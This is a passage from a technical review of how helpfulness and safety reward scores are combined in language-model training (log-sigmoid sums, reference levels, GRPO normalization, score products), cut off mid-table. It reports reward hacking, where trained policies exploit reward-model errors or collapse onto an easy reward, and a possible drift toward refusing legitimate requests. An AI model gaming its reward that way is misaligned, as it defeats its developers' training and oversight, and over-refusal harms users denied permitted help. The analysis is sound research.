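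Trading A away is even harder here than the ratio of 55 suggests. If the lopsided response lost 0.1 points on A, its reward would fall by about 0.056. Raising B from 0.99 to a perfect 1 would add only 0.010, so no gain on B could offset the loss.

The protection is much weaker for responses that are bad on both properties. Far below the reference, the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line with a slope close to 1, so adding the transformed scores is nearly the same as adding the centered scores. A gain in helpfulness can then offset an almost equal loss in safety, which it cannot do once helpfulness is already good. For example, a response that scores −5 on both helpfulness and safety gets a total of −10.01, while one that scores −3 on helpfulness and −7 on safety gets −10.05. The two nearly tie, although the second is far less safe.

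### Reference levels in place of weights

Wang and colleagues add the transformed scores without weights because, they argue, weights would have no clear motivation or interpretation. This slightly overstates the case, since counting the safety term twice, for example, would amount to requiring two independent judgments that the response is safe. But the reference levels already do a similar job, because each one determines how soon further gains in its property stop mattering.

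Suppose the starting model's helpfulness scores for a prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, and a response scores 1 point above the median. The reference level decides how much a further improvement is worth:

| Helpfulness reference | Chance of being good | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 75th percentile | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 85th percentile | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The higher the helpfulness reference, the longer training focuses on improving helpfulness before it shifts to safety. Unlike a weight, a reference level is also something a developer can check, by reading responses that score near it and judging whether they are good enough.

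The reference levels should be neither too high nor too low. If both are 10 points too high, every response falls far below them, where the log-sigmoid is nearly a straight line. The balanced and lopsided responses then tie again at about −15.6, because a high score on one reward fully compensates for a low score on the other. If both are 10 points too low, the two responses score −0.00001 and −0.00006, which leaves almost no difference for training to learn from. The paper recommends a level that represents a good response, that the model can realistically reach, and at which the reward model still makes meaningful predictions.

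For training on harmlessness alone, Wang and colleagues used canned refusals as reference responses, with variations on "I can't answer that". A canned refusal says nothing about what a helpful answer looks like, so for helpfulness they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and aimed for the 85th percentile of their scores. They didn't read the percentile off the samples directly. They assumed that the scores for each prompt follow a bell curve, trained one model to predict its mean and another to predict its standard deviation, and set

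r_ref(x) = predicted mean + s · predicted standard deviation

where s depends on the percentile. A value of 0.7 gives roughly the 75th.

When the researchers combined the two goals, they lowered the reference levels, because satisfying both goals at once is harder and the reward is therefore less likely to flatten out too early. For best-of-k sampling, they used the median for both goals, because equal weights had worked best for the weighted sum. For reinforcement learning, where a helpfulness weight of 0.6 had worked best, they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. They say these choices are probably not optimal. The new formula has no weights, but the researchers still used the earlier weights to choose the reference levels. A developer starting from scratch would have to search for good levels instead of good weights.

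Switching from canned refusals to the median also changes what "safe" means. A refusal is a roughly fixed standard, while the median depends on how the starting model behaves. Suppose the median response to some dangerous prompt scores 2 points below a canned refusal, and a new response scores 1 point below the refusal. The new response has a 73% chance of being good if the reference is the median and a 27% chance if the reference is the refusal. On prompts where the starting model usually gives harmful answers, a response can be good by the median standard and still be harmful.

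### Beating a random response instead

Two related methods arrive at a log-probability without choosing a reference response at all. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, work out how often each response wins in best-of-N sampling, another name for best-of-k sampling. If ties are negligible, the result is

π₀(y | x) · p(y)^(N−1) · N

where p(y) is the chance that a random response from the starting model scores no higher than y. The exponent is there because the winner has to beat N − 1 competitors. This has the same form as the target distribution of Wang and colleagues, with log p(y) as the reward and 1 / (N − 1) as the penalty strength, so picking the best of 11 responses corresponds to β = 0.1. Sessa and colleagues note that the shape of the logarithm pushes the model to avoid bad responses more than to seek out excellent ones.

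*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same objective in a different way. It replaces each raw score with the share of the starting model's responses that score lower, counting ties as half. It then shows that using the logarithm of this share as the reward gives the same training objective as methods that imitate best-of-N sampling.

Both methods use only the order of the scores, so the reward model's offset and scale don't affect them, but they also ignore how large the differences are. Suppose the starting model gives 100 harmless answers to a gardening question, with safety scores spread between 5.0 and 5.1. The lowest-scoring answer has a p(y) of 0.01 and a reward of −4.6, while the highest gets 0. The log-sigmoid, with the median score as its reference, gives them −0.72 and −0.67. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would prefer the highest-scoring answer to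 the lowest only 52% of the time, so a gap of 0.05 describes the difference far better than one of 4.6.

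## The assumptions behind the AND reading and the experiments that test it

The log-sigmoid sum trains a policy to give answers that are good on every property, but only if several assumptions hold. Wang and colleagues tested it on helpfulness and harmlessness, where it beat the best weighted sum of raw scores. But their experiment was small and included few of the prompts on which the assumptions are most doubtful.

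### The experiment with helpfulness and harmlessness

Wang and colleagues used Anthropic's preference data, with about 44,000 examples for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Each example contains the start of a conversation, two possible replies and a label for the better one. They used half of each set to train the reward models and half for reinforcement learning. The reward models were versions of T5-base, a Google language model with 220 million parameters. The policy was PaLM-2-XXS, a small member of Google's PaLM 2 family, which the researchers first fine-tuned on the preferred replies from the helpfulness data.

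They then trained it with PPO for 20,000 steps, long enough for every run to converge. They repeated this with many KL penalty strengths, which let them compare policies that had moved about equally far from the starting model.

Before combining the two goals, the experiments trained policies on each one separately. Two other models judged the results: T5-XXL, a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and a PaLM 2 model prompted to pick the better reply. According to both judges, the log-sigmoid reward beat the raw score at every KL distance. It also produced fewer very low and very high scores. The policies trained on raw scores had learned shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists in the helpfulness task, or telling users to see a therapist, doctor or lawyer in the harmlessness task. Both shortcuts were much less common with the log-sigmoid reward.

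For the combined goal, a response counted as a win if T5-XXL scored it above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The starting model would win 25% of the time if its two scores were independent, but they were negatively correlated, so its win rate was probably lower.

The log-sigmoid sum won more often than the best weighted sum, both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-k sampling with k up to 191. Best-of-k doesn't train the policy, so the advantage there can't come from easier optimization. Best-of-k also stays close to the starting model. The standard upper bound on its KL divergence, log k − (k − 1)/k, is about 4.3 for k = 191.

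The researchers attribute the gain at low KL mainly to the AND effect, because little exploitation of the reward models can occur when the policy has barely changed. At high KL, the weighted sum's win rate fell, which they attribute to such exploitation, and the gain became much larger.

They also compared the helpfulness and harmlessness scores of each response, for best-of-191 and for reinforcement learning policies at a KL of about 14. The two scores were often similar with the log-sigmoid sum, but one was often much higher than the other with the weighted sum. The weighted sum pushed harmlessness scores very high even though harmlessness had the smaller weight. The policy trained on the weighted sum then kept its helpfulness scores up by exploiting errors in the helpfulness model more than a policy trained on helpfulness alone did.

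### How far the results go

The definition of a win favors the log-sigmoid sum. In the best-of-k test, the log-sigmoid sum's reference levels were the starting model's medians, and a response had to beat those same medians to win. A weighted sum is designed to produce a high average instead. Wang and colleagues made the comparison fairer by choosing the weight that won most often. But the win rate counts a response just below the safety median and a seriously dangerous one as equal losses, so it can't show which rule produces fewer of the dangerous ones.

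The judge, T5-XXL, was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller reward models, so it can share any errors that come from the annotators. Only this judge evaluated the combined results, and no human raters checked them. The choice of reference levels also used the weights that had worked best for the baseline. The models were tiny by current standards, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

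No independent group appears to have repeated the combined experiment. The closest later test is in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025), by Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues. Nagpal also worked on the earlier paper. The later experiment used the same Anthropic data and Gemma 2B, another small Google model. It didn't test the log-sigmoid sum, because it transformed only the harmlessness score, with a different curve, and added the raw helpfulness score. Excluding ties, an AI judge preferred the new model to one trained on the raw sum 75% of the time for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness. The result supports reshaping a safety score, though the researchers searched for good settings for their curve, while the baseline was a plain sum with equal weights.

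Fu and colleagues tested the log-sigmoid itself, but only on a single reward. They used PPO to train a two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The reference was the 85th percentile, as in the original single-property experiment on helpfulness. The table compares the results with the starting model's. The win rate corrects for answer length, and MT-Bench is a conversation test scored up to 10.

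| Training reward | Win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1 | 1.93 |
| Raw score, standardized with a running mean and deviation | 0.03 | 1.51 |
| Log-sigmoid of the centered score | 47.6 | 4.82 |
| Sigmoid of the centered score | 70.8 | 5.06 |

The log-sigmoid prevented the near-total collapse seen with raw scores, but the reward still rose while the win rate fell. The plain sigmoid, which Fu and colleagues propose, did much better. They argue that a reward should be bounded because extreme values make it harder to train PPO's critic, the network that predicts future reward. The log-sigmoid has only an upper bound.

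The weak KL penalty may also have contributed. Fu and colleagues set β to 0.005, while Wang and colleagues used values from about 0.02 to 0.14 for the log-sigmoid on helpfulness. With β at 0.005, raising the chance of beating the reference from 0.80 to 0.99 increases the reward by only 0.21, but at the theoretical optimum it multiplies a response's relative probability by e⁴³. Fu and colleagues found that above about 0.8, the reward model's estimates no longer track judged quality well. Much of the optimization pressure would therefore go toward differences that the model can't measure reliably.

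### When the two judgments aren't independent

The log-sigmoid sum multiplies the probabilities that a response is good on each property, which is correct only if the two judgments are independent. Without that assumption, the reward models leave a range of possibilities. If the separate probabilities are p and q, the probability that a response is good on both lies between

max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q)

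The lower bound applies when the two groups of judges who object overlap as little as possible, and the upper bound when they overlap as much as possible.

| Good on A | Good on B | Lowest joint probability | If independent | Highest joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.4455 | 0.45 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

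The first two rows are the balanced and lopsided responses from the earlier example. The balanced one has a joint probability of at least 0.80 and the lopsided one at most 0.45, so the balanced one ranks higher whether or not independence holds. The assumption matters much more for responses that judges disagree about.

Suppose a response gives instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Half of the judges believe the instructions would work, so they call the response helpful but unsafe. The other half think the instructions are nonsense and call it unhelpful but safe. Each property has a probability of 0.5, so the formula gives a joint probability of 0.25, even though no judge considers the response both helpful and safe. The rule would rank it slightly above a response with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.80, whose product is 0.24, although at least 10% of judges would call the second response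 both helpful and safe.

More properties make the range wider. If a response has a 0.9 chance of being good on each of ten properties, the product of those probabilities is about 0.35, but the true probability that it is good on all ten could be anything from 0 to 0.9.

A developer could avoid the assumption by asking the same annotators both questions about each response and training one model to predict whether both answers are yes. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data can't supply these labels because Anthropic collected the two sets of comparisons separately. A joint model would also lose the flexibility of separate scores.

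### When the reference level is wrong

Wang and colleagues tested the two parts of the transformation separately on the helpfulness task. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid gave about the same results as using raw scores, as the theory predicts, because the reference score depends only on the prompt and cancels out of the optimal policy. Applying the log-sigmoid to uncentered scores gave worse results than using raw scores.

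The uncentered version in effect uses a reference level of zero for every prompt, so each prompt's arbitrary offset determines how much a preference counts. After the transformation, a one-point gap between two responses becomes 0.0035 if they score 6.2 and 5.2, but 0.99 if they score −3.8 and −4.8.

Results from Fu and colleagues independently support centering. An uncentered sigmoid did much worse than a centered one, and a single reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten. However, a fixed threshold of zero on the raw harmlessness score worked for Maura-Rivero and colleagues. They picked it from a small set of values using validation data, so zero may just have suited that reward model. The *Poolwise* filtering experiment showed that the offsets of trained reward models aren't completely random, and a fixed threshold can work when the offsets vary little between prompts.

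Centering helps only if the estimated reference is roughly right. When it is correct, a small gain in the score of a response exactly at the intended level raises the reward by half as much, a slope of 0.50. The slope falls to 0.27 if the estimate is one point too low and rises to 0.73 if it is one point too high. A one-point error can therefore unintentionally change a property's influence by almost half.

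The method for estimating reference levels makes such errors likely on some prompts. It assumes that the starting model's scores for each prompt follow a bell curve, but on a dangerous request the model may either refuse or comply, with little in between. Suppose 80% of its responses are refusals with a safety score of 3 and the rest are compliant answers with a score of −3. The true median is 3, but the estimate would be 1.8, because a bell curve's median equals its mean. Refusals would then count as 1.2 points better than the reference instead of equal to it. If the proportions were reversed, compliant answers would be 1.2 points below the estimated median, even though they would be the typical response.

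### When both scores are far below the reference

Far below the reference, the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line, so a higher score on one measure can again make up for a lower score on the other. A response with centered scores of −6 for safety and −2 for helpfulness has a log-sigmoid sum of −8.13, while a response with −4 on both has a sum of −8.04. If the first response's helpfulness rises to −1.8, its sum becomes −7.96 and it overtakes the balanced response.

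The table shows how this compensation depends on the level of the scores. In each row, both properties start at the same centered score, and then one gets worse.

| Starting score on both | Gain on the other property that offsets a loss of 0.5 | Largest loss that any gain can offset |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.50 | 4.04 |
| −2 | 0.53 | 2.24 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.70 |

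At −4, a one-point gain in helpfulness offsets a safety loss of almost one point, much as in an equally weighted sum, and larger gains can offset a loss of up to four points. At the reference level, a gain in helpfulness can offset a safety loss of at most 1.1 points.

This weakness affects only responses that are poor on both properties. A detailed answer to a dangerous question usually has a high helpfulness score, where the helpfulness curve is already flat. But a high reference level can put many ordinary responses in the nearly linear range. If the starting model's scores have a standard deviation of 3, the 85th percentile is about 3.1 points above the median, so half of all responses are at least that far below it. Wang and colleagues lowered the reference levels when they combined the two goals, which also reduces this problem.

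### When no response is good on both properties

Some prompts may have no response that is good on every property. If a user asks for working instructions to build a bomb, an answer that is more helpful than a detailed set of instructions is very unlikely to be safer than a refusal. The formula still ranks the responses, because the sigmoid never reaches zero. The response that comes closest to passing on every property ranks highest, and it may be the dangerous one.

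Here are two invented responses to such a request. The safety reference is a polite refusal, and the helpfulness reference is a fairly detailed answer from the starting model.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Log-sigmoid sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1 | −6 | −6.32 |
| Refusal | −6 | 0 | −6.70 |

The dangerous answer has the higher sum, and at β = 0.1, training would multiply its probability relative to the refusal by about 45. If the helpfulness reference were two points lower, the dangerous answer would score 3 for helpfulness and the refusal −4. The sums would become −6.05 and −4.71, putting the refusal well ahead. The ranking on such prompts therefore depends on how much helpfulness the developer demands from an answer to a request that the model shouldn't fulfill.

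One remedy is to choose the helpfulness reference according to the type of prompt. For a harmful request, the reference could be a refusal that explains the risk and offers a legal alternative, so a safe response can meet both standards. The theorem allows this, but the developer would have to identify harmful prompts first, as Llama 2's rule does using tags. Redefining helpfulness itself, as in SAVeR², would have a similar effect.

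The combined experiment provides little evidence about these cases, because Wang and colleagues used only prompts from the helpfulness data for reinforcement learning. They did this because of the tension between the two goals, which had earlier led Anthropic's researchers to train on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. Wang and colleagues suggest that adding transformed scores removes the need to adjust the mix of data, but they didn't test that claim on harmful prompts in this experiment.

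*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when two goals can rarely be met together. The researchers trained language models on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for an answer that is a negative number. The correct answer is negative in only about 5% of the problems, so on the rest no response can earn both rewards. The researchers compared the sum of the rewards with their minimum, a strict AND that gives a reward only when both conditions hold, and with a gated reward, which counts the second condition only if the answer is correct. The table shows the percentage of problems that each model solved within four attempts and the percentage of its answers that were negative.

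| Training reward | Solved, Qwen3-1.7B | Negative, Qwen3-1.7B | Solved, Qwen3-4B | Negative, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | 0.7 | 7.6 | 0.5 |
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 3.6 | 63.4 | 3.9 |
| Sum | 2.6 | 99.9 | 4.1 | 100.0 |
| Minimum | 38.7 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 76.1 |
| Gated | 49.4 | 3.3 | 63.2 | 4.1 |

On most problems, the minimum gives every response a reward of zero, so the model learns nothing from them. The smaller model still improved, though less than with a reward for correctness alone. The larger model learned to give negative answers, probably because only those had ever received any reward.

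The minimum also failed when the second reward was for answers under 200 tokens, even though short correct solutions exist. After training, the smaller model solved 14.2% of the problems and the larger one 21.9%, with answers of about nine tokens. A long correct solution received no reward, whereas a bare guess was occasionally right and so received one. With the gated reward, which gives partial credit to a long correct solution, the models solved 45.3% and 58.1%.

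These experiments used exact yes-or-no rewards, not learned scores for helpfulness and safety. The log-sigmoid sum also gives partial credit, which the minimum doesn't. But the results show that "good on both" can be a poor training target when the policy seldom produces responses that meet it. The gated rule avoids this problem by making one goal primary, though Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may not suit tasks with several primary goals.

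### When the optimizer rescales the rewards

The theory also assumes that the optimizer uses the transformed reward unchanged. GRPO breaks this assumption by normalizing rewards within each group, which can enlarge the differences that the log-sigmoid shrank. This is an inference from the formulas, since no published experiment appears to isolate the effect.

Suppose a policy gives four safe, helpful responses to a harmless question and four responses with very different safety scores to a dangerous request. The table shows the responses' centered scores and what happens to them.

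| Prompt | Helpfulness | Safety | Chance of being good on both | Log-sigmoid sum | After group normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 3 | 5 | 0.946 | −0.055 | −1.64 |
| Harmless | 4 | 5 | 0.975 | −0.025 | 0.05 |
| Harmless | 5 | 5 | 0.987 | −0.013 | 0.68 |
| Harmless | 6 | 5 | 0.991 | −0.009 | 0.92 |
| Dangerous | 0 | −3 | 0.024 | −3.74 | −1.59 |
| Dangerous | 0 | −1 | 0.134 | −2.01 | −0.11 |
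| Dangerous | 0 | 1 | 0.366 | −1.01 | 0.74 |
| Dangerous | 0 | 3 | 0.476 | −0.74 | 0.96 |

The log-sigmoid sums vary 65 times as much for the dangerous request as for the harmless question. Group normalization makes the two sets of rewards almost the same, so training pushes the policy as strongly to improve an already good answer as to stop giving a dangerous one.

Normalizing all eight rewards together would preserve most of the difference between the two prompts. The gap between the best and worst response would be 0.04 for the harmless question and 2.41 for the dangerous request, compared with about 2.55 for both under group normalization. Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation, as Gao and colleagues do. A constant of 0.0001 would hardly change these results, because the smaller of the two groups' standard deviations is 0.018.

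Group normalization keeps the order of the responses to a prompt and the relative size of the gaps between them, so the log-sigmoid can still favor a balanced response within a group. In the example with full compliance, refusal and a careful partial answer, normalizing the log-sigmoid sums gives −0.71 each for compliance and refusal, and 1.41 for the partial answer, which came last when GDPO normalized the raw scores separately. However, after group normalization the log-sigmoid no longer directs more of the training toward prompts with poor responses.

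Normalizing the transformed scores separately, as GDPO would, can undo even this. The two earlier answers to a gardening question scored −1 and 1 for helpfulness and 5.1 and 5.0 for safety. After the log-sigmoid, the second answer is ahead by 1.0 on helpfulness and behind by only 0.0006 on safety. But in a group of two, separate normalization turns each pair of scores into −1 and 1, so both answers total 0 and tie. The effect is less extreme in larger groups. In the three-response example, the partial answer would still come first, with a total of 1.06 compared with −0.53 for each of the others.

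With yes-or-no rewards, the log-sigmoid sum loses its AND character. If both rewards are either 0 or 1 and go through the same curve, the sum has only three possible values, for zero, one or two successes. With a reference of 0.5, these are −1.95, −1.45 and −0.95. They are equally spaced, like 0, 1 and 2, so group normalization gives exactly the same result as for the plain sum. The log-sigmoid sum would therefore collapse in the experiment with negative answers, as the plain sum did.

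Li and colleagues prove a more general result for a simplified version of GRPO without a KL penalty. Their model has two yes-or-no rewards, one easy and one hard, and a policy that chooses between going for the easy reward, going for the hard one, and doing something that earns neither. Going for the easy reward always earns it. Going for the hard reward sometimes fails. Write η for the chance that a response earns both rewards at once, and ρ for the chance of earning the hard reward when it doesn't. If f(1, 0) is the combined reward for one success and f(0, 0) the reward for none, going for the easy reward pays more on average, by

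(1 − η) · (1 − ρ) · [f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)]

With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the advantage is only 9% of the value of one success, but the policy still ends up always choosing the easy option, regardless of how often it chose that option at the start. This holds for every rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for a single success, including the log-sigmoid sum with equal reference levels. If safety is the easy reward, because a refusal almost always earns it, this could push a model toward refusing difficult but legitimate requests. But real helpfulness and safety scores are graded, and a KL penalty would slow or stop the drift.

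A smaller weight on the easy reward doesn't reliably help. When no response in a group earns the hard reward, only two reward values remain, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. Li and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the reward for negative answers. With the smaller Qwen model, every weight eventually led to almost 100% negative answers.

Skipping the division would preserve the shape of the log-sigmoid, but training may then fail. In the NVIDIA experiment on tool calling, the model trained without the division never learned the required format. In the mathematics experiments, training on the plain sum also collapsed without it.

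Fu and colleagues offer indirect evidence that a curve matters less under GRPO, since their centered sigmoid helped much more with PPO. Under GRPO, the sigmoid still reduced the decline for Llama 3.1 8B, whose win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with raw scores but ended near 0.62 with the sigmoid. For Qwen3-4B, raw scores did slightly better than the sigmoid (0.84 versus 0.81). The researchers attribute the weaker effect to GRPO having no critic for extreme rewards to destabilize. Group normalization could also explain it, and their experiments don't separate the two explanations.

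## Products of bounded scores and curves that punish low scores

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, a model whose safety training used a reward that multiplies two scores. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, call the method safe-completion training. For a response with a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, the reward is

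r = h · s

The safety score measures how well the answer follows OpenAI's written policy for that kind of request. It is 1 for full compliance, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a minor or borderline one. An answer with a severe violation therefore gets a reward of 0, however helpful it is.

When both scores are above zero, one can still make up for the other, within limits. The product can't exceed the smaller score, so a response with a safety score of 0.1 can earn at most 0.1, whereas the average of its two scores could be as high as 0.55. But a fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.7 earns 0.7, which beats a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.6. The safety scores given to borderline answers therefore affect how helpfulness trades off against safety, as weights do in a sum. A developer who wanted a stricter rule could square the safety score,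 which would lower 0.7 to 0.49.

### Direct and indirect helpfulness

OpenAI had trained its earlier reasoning model o3 to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. The researchers illustrate the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same information, the electrical specifications for igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 fully answered the version phrased as an engineering exercise and refused the one that began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen". GPT-5 declined to give figures even for the engineering version. It pointed to fire-safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

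Such an answer can get a high helpfulness score because a response needs to do well on only one of two kinds of helpfulness, direct or indirect. Direct helpfulness is how well a response does what the user asked. Indirect helpfulness is how well it serves the user's underlying goals and well-being in other ways, such as by suggesting relevant alternatives or explaining a refusal clearly.

Here are three possible answers to a dangerous request, with invented scores:

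| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Bare refusal | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The policy has a strong incentive to move from the bare refusal to the useful one, since that multiplies its reward by six. But the average ranks the three answers in the same order as the product, so in this case the multiplication matters less than the broad definition of helpfulness, which lets safe answers score well on requests that the model shouldn't fulfill. The log-sigmoid sum can fail on such requests if its helpfulness reference is a detailed answer.

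The product is also 0 whenever either score is 0. If the bare refusal had a helpfulness score of exactly 0, it would earn the same reward as the full instructions, so training would not favor the refusal.

### The product and its logarithm

If h and s are probabilities, the logarithm of their product, log h + log s, has the same form as the log-sigmoid sum. The logarithm rises whenever the product does, so both rank the responses to a prompt in the same order, and best-of-k sampling would pick the same response with either. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the differences between rewards, which is very different for the product and its logarithm.

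With the product, a safety score of 0 lowers a response's reward by at most 1 point. At β = 1, the optimal policy raises the probability of a perfect answer relative to a severe violation by a factor of only e ≈ 2.7. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. If the reward uses the logarithm of the safety score instead, a score of 0 gives a reward of minus infinity, so the optimal policy would never produce the violation. The log-sigmoid sum stays finite because a sigmoid never reaches 0, but its penalties can grow without limit.

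The same difference affects averages over many answers. Suppose one policy gives nine perfect answers, each with a product of 1, and one severe violation with a product of 0, while another gives ten answers that each have a product of 0.85. The first policy averages 0.90 and the second 0.85, so the average product ranks the policy that sometimes does serious harm higher. If we average the logarithm of the product instead, the first policy's average is minus infinity. Even if the violation had a product of 0.01, the first policy would still rank lower, with an average of −0.46 compared with −0.16. The product keeps a helpful answer from offsetting its own severe violation, but good answers to other users can still offset it when products are averaged.

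The two rewards also differ in how much they rise when safety improves slightly. The slope of the product with respect to safety is h, while the slope of the logarithm is 1 / s. The table shows what a response gains when its safety score rises by 0.05.

| Helpfulness | Safety before | Safety after | Gain in product | Gain in logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.0025 | 0.69 |
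| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.045 | 0.69 |

When both scores are low, the product barely changes when either one improves slightly, so a policy that starts out unsafe and unhelpful gets little guidance. The logarithm gives its strongest signal at low scores. The last row shows that, under the product, a dangerous but very helpful answer does gain from becoming safer, though no more than an answer that is already safe.

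The logarithm's sensitivity also magnifies errors. If a reward model mistakenly gives a harmless answer a safety score of 0.001 instead of 0.9, the product falls by at most 0.9 and the logarithm by 6.8. Fu and colleagues argue that rewards should be bounded because extreme values make PPO's critic harder to train, and this argument favors the product here.

Group normalization would remove much of the difference in strength. If four responses to a prompt have products of 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004, dividing by their standard deviation turns these differences into a full-sized training signal. Normalization can't help if all four products are exactly 0. OpenAI's paper doesn't name its reinforcement learning algorithm, so it's unclear whether weak signals were a problem for GPT-5.

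### What safe-completion training achieved

To test the method, OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, a small reasoning model. One received the older refusal training and the other safe-completion training, with the same architecture, amount of safety training and other data. OpenAI also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, but they differ in many other ways.

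Human reviewers compared the models' answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts related to illicit behavior. Three to five people judged each pair of answers without knowing which model wrote which. They rated each answer's safety from 0 to 3, with 2 or more counting as safe, and chose the more helpful answer or called a tie. They used their own judgment of what was safe and did not see OpenAI's policy.

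| Model | Share of answers rated safe | Share of comparisons won on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, refusal training | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Small model, safe-completion training | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o3 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.90 | 0.56 |

In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model was much more helpful and slightly safer. The average safety rating rose from 2.51 to 2.57, a statistically significant difference, and the share of answers with the lowest rating fell by a third. Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion model when asked which answer better balanced helpfulness and avoiding harm.

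OpenAI also had an AI grader check four answers from each model to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts, which could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose. On clearly malicious prompts, safety was about the same overall but slightly worse in the illicit behavior category. The researchers think these extra failures were mostly minor. The reward may encourage such failures because an answer that breaks the policy only slightly keeps most of its reward.

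Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, where the average score increased by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. A bare refusal scores 1, safety education 2 and useful alternatives 3, so a model can gain two points without doing any of what the user asked. The grader scored helpfulness only for safe answers, so the two averages may cover somewhat different prompts.

Another test used 620 prompts related to biological risks, including harmless ones that only sounded dangerous. A separate AI grader rated the severity of the unsafe answers. GPT-5 Thinking gave fewer unsafe answers than o3, and 14.7% of them were in the two highest categories of harm (3.7% in the highest and 11.0% in the next), compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, the model with safe-completion training was equally safe on these prompts and scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

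It is unknown how much multiplying the scores contributed to these results, because OpenAI changed the whole training method. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on example answers that chose between a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal with alternatives, while the older method's examples chose only between complying and refusing. OpenAI also revised its policy on illicit behavior to judge answers by whether they would make wrongdoing materially easier, rather than by whether the user seemed to be asking for advice on wrongdoing. The new reward gives credit for indirect helpfulness, whereas the old one depended on whether the model had refused correctly. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues report no run that adds the same two scores instead of multiplying them.

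### Sums and products in the same experiment

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* reports such a comparison, though with different rewards and much smaller models. The researchers trained models with GRPO on the sum of several rewards and on their product. They also tried GDPO and their own method, PRISM.

In the first task, models answered multiple-choice science questions. One reward was 1 if the answer was correct and the other was 1 if it had the required format, so their product was 1 only when both were. The overall score averages, over two benchmarks, the percentages of answers that were correct, correctly formatted, and both.

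| Model | Sum | Product | GDPO | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 41.44 | 44.40 | 44.96 | 62.73 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 63.18 | 54.27 | 63.30 | 71.34 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 68.71 | 67.55 | 68.01 | 69.31 |

(PRISM's 71.34 appears to contain an arithmetic error. Recalculated from the paper's individual percentages, it would be about 65.9, which is still the highest in its row.)

The product did better than the sum for the DeepSeek model, much worse for the smaller Qwen model and slightly worse for the larger one. The smaller Qwen model did worse almost entirely because it used the right format less often on GPQA, the harder benchmark. It answered 27.90% of GPQA questions correctly with either method, but used the right format 77.46% of the time when trained on the sum and 37.95% when trained on the product.

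A shortage of successes could explain this. Training used groups of four responses, and if a model meets both criteria 6% of the time, about 78% of its groups contain no success. In those groups, the product gives every response a zero, while the sum still rewards correct formatting. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in the minimum of two yes-or-no rewards, which equals the product of the two rewards. But the DeepSeek model never used the required format on the benchmarks before training, and it did better with the product, so the explanation is incomplete. Chance differences between training runs may account for part of the pattern.

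In the second task, a Qwen model learned to call software tools. It used the correct format in 88.22% of cases when trained with the product, compared with 64.43% for the sum. Strict accuracy was also higher with the product, at 33.71% against 27.82%, but lenient accuracy was about the same. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward was 0 or 1, so correctness probably dominated the sum. With the product, however, a completely wrong call in the right format would earn −3 · 1 = −3, and the same call in the wrong format would earn −3 · 0 = 0, so breaking the format would raise the reward. The paper doesn't mention rescaling the rewards to prevent this.

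The third task is the most relevant because it combined a helpfulness reward model with a safety score from a cost model. The table shows the average usefulness and harmlessness scores on three sets of test prompts.

| Test prompts | Sum | Product | GDPO | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 3.03 / 3.49 | 3.02 / 3.48 | 2.95 / 3.44 | 3.17 / 3.65 |
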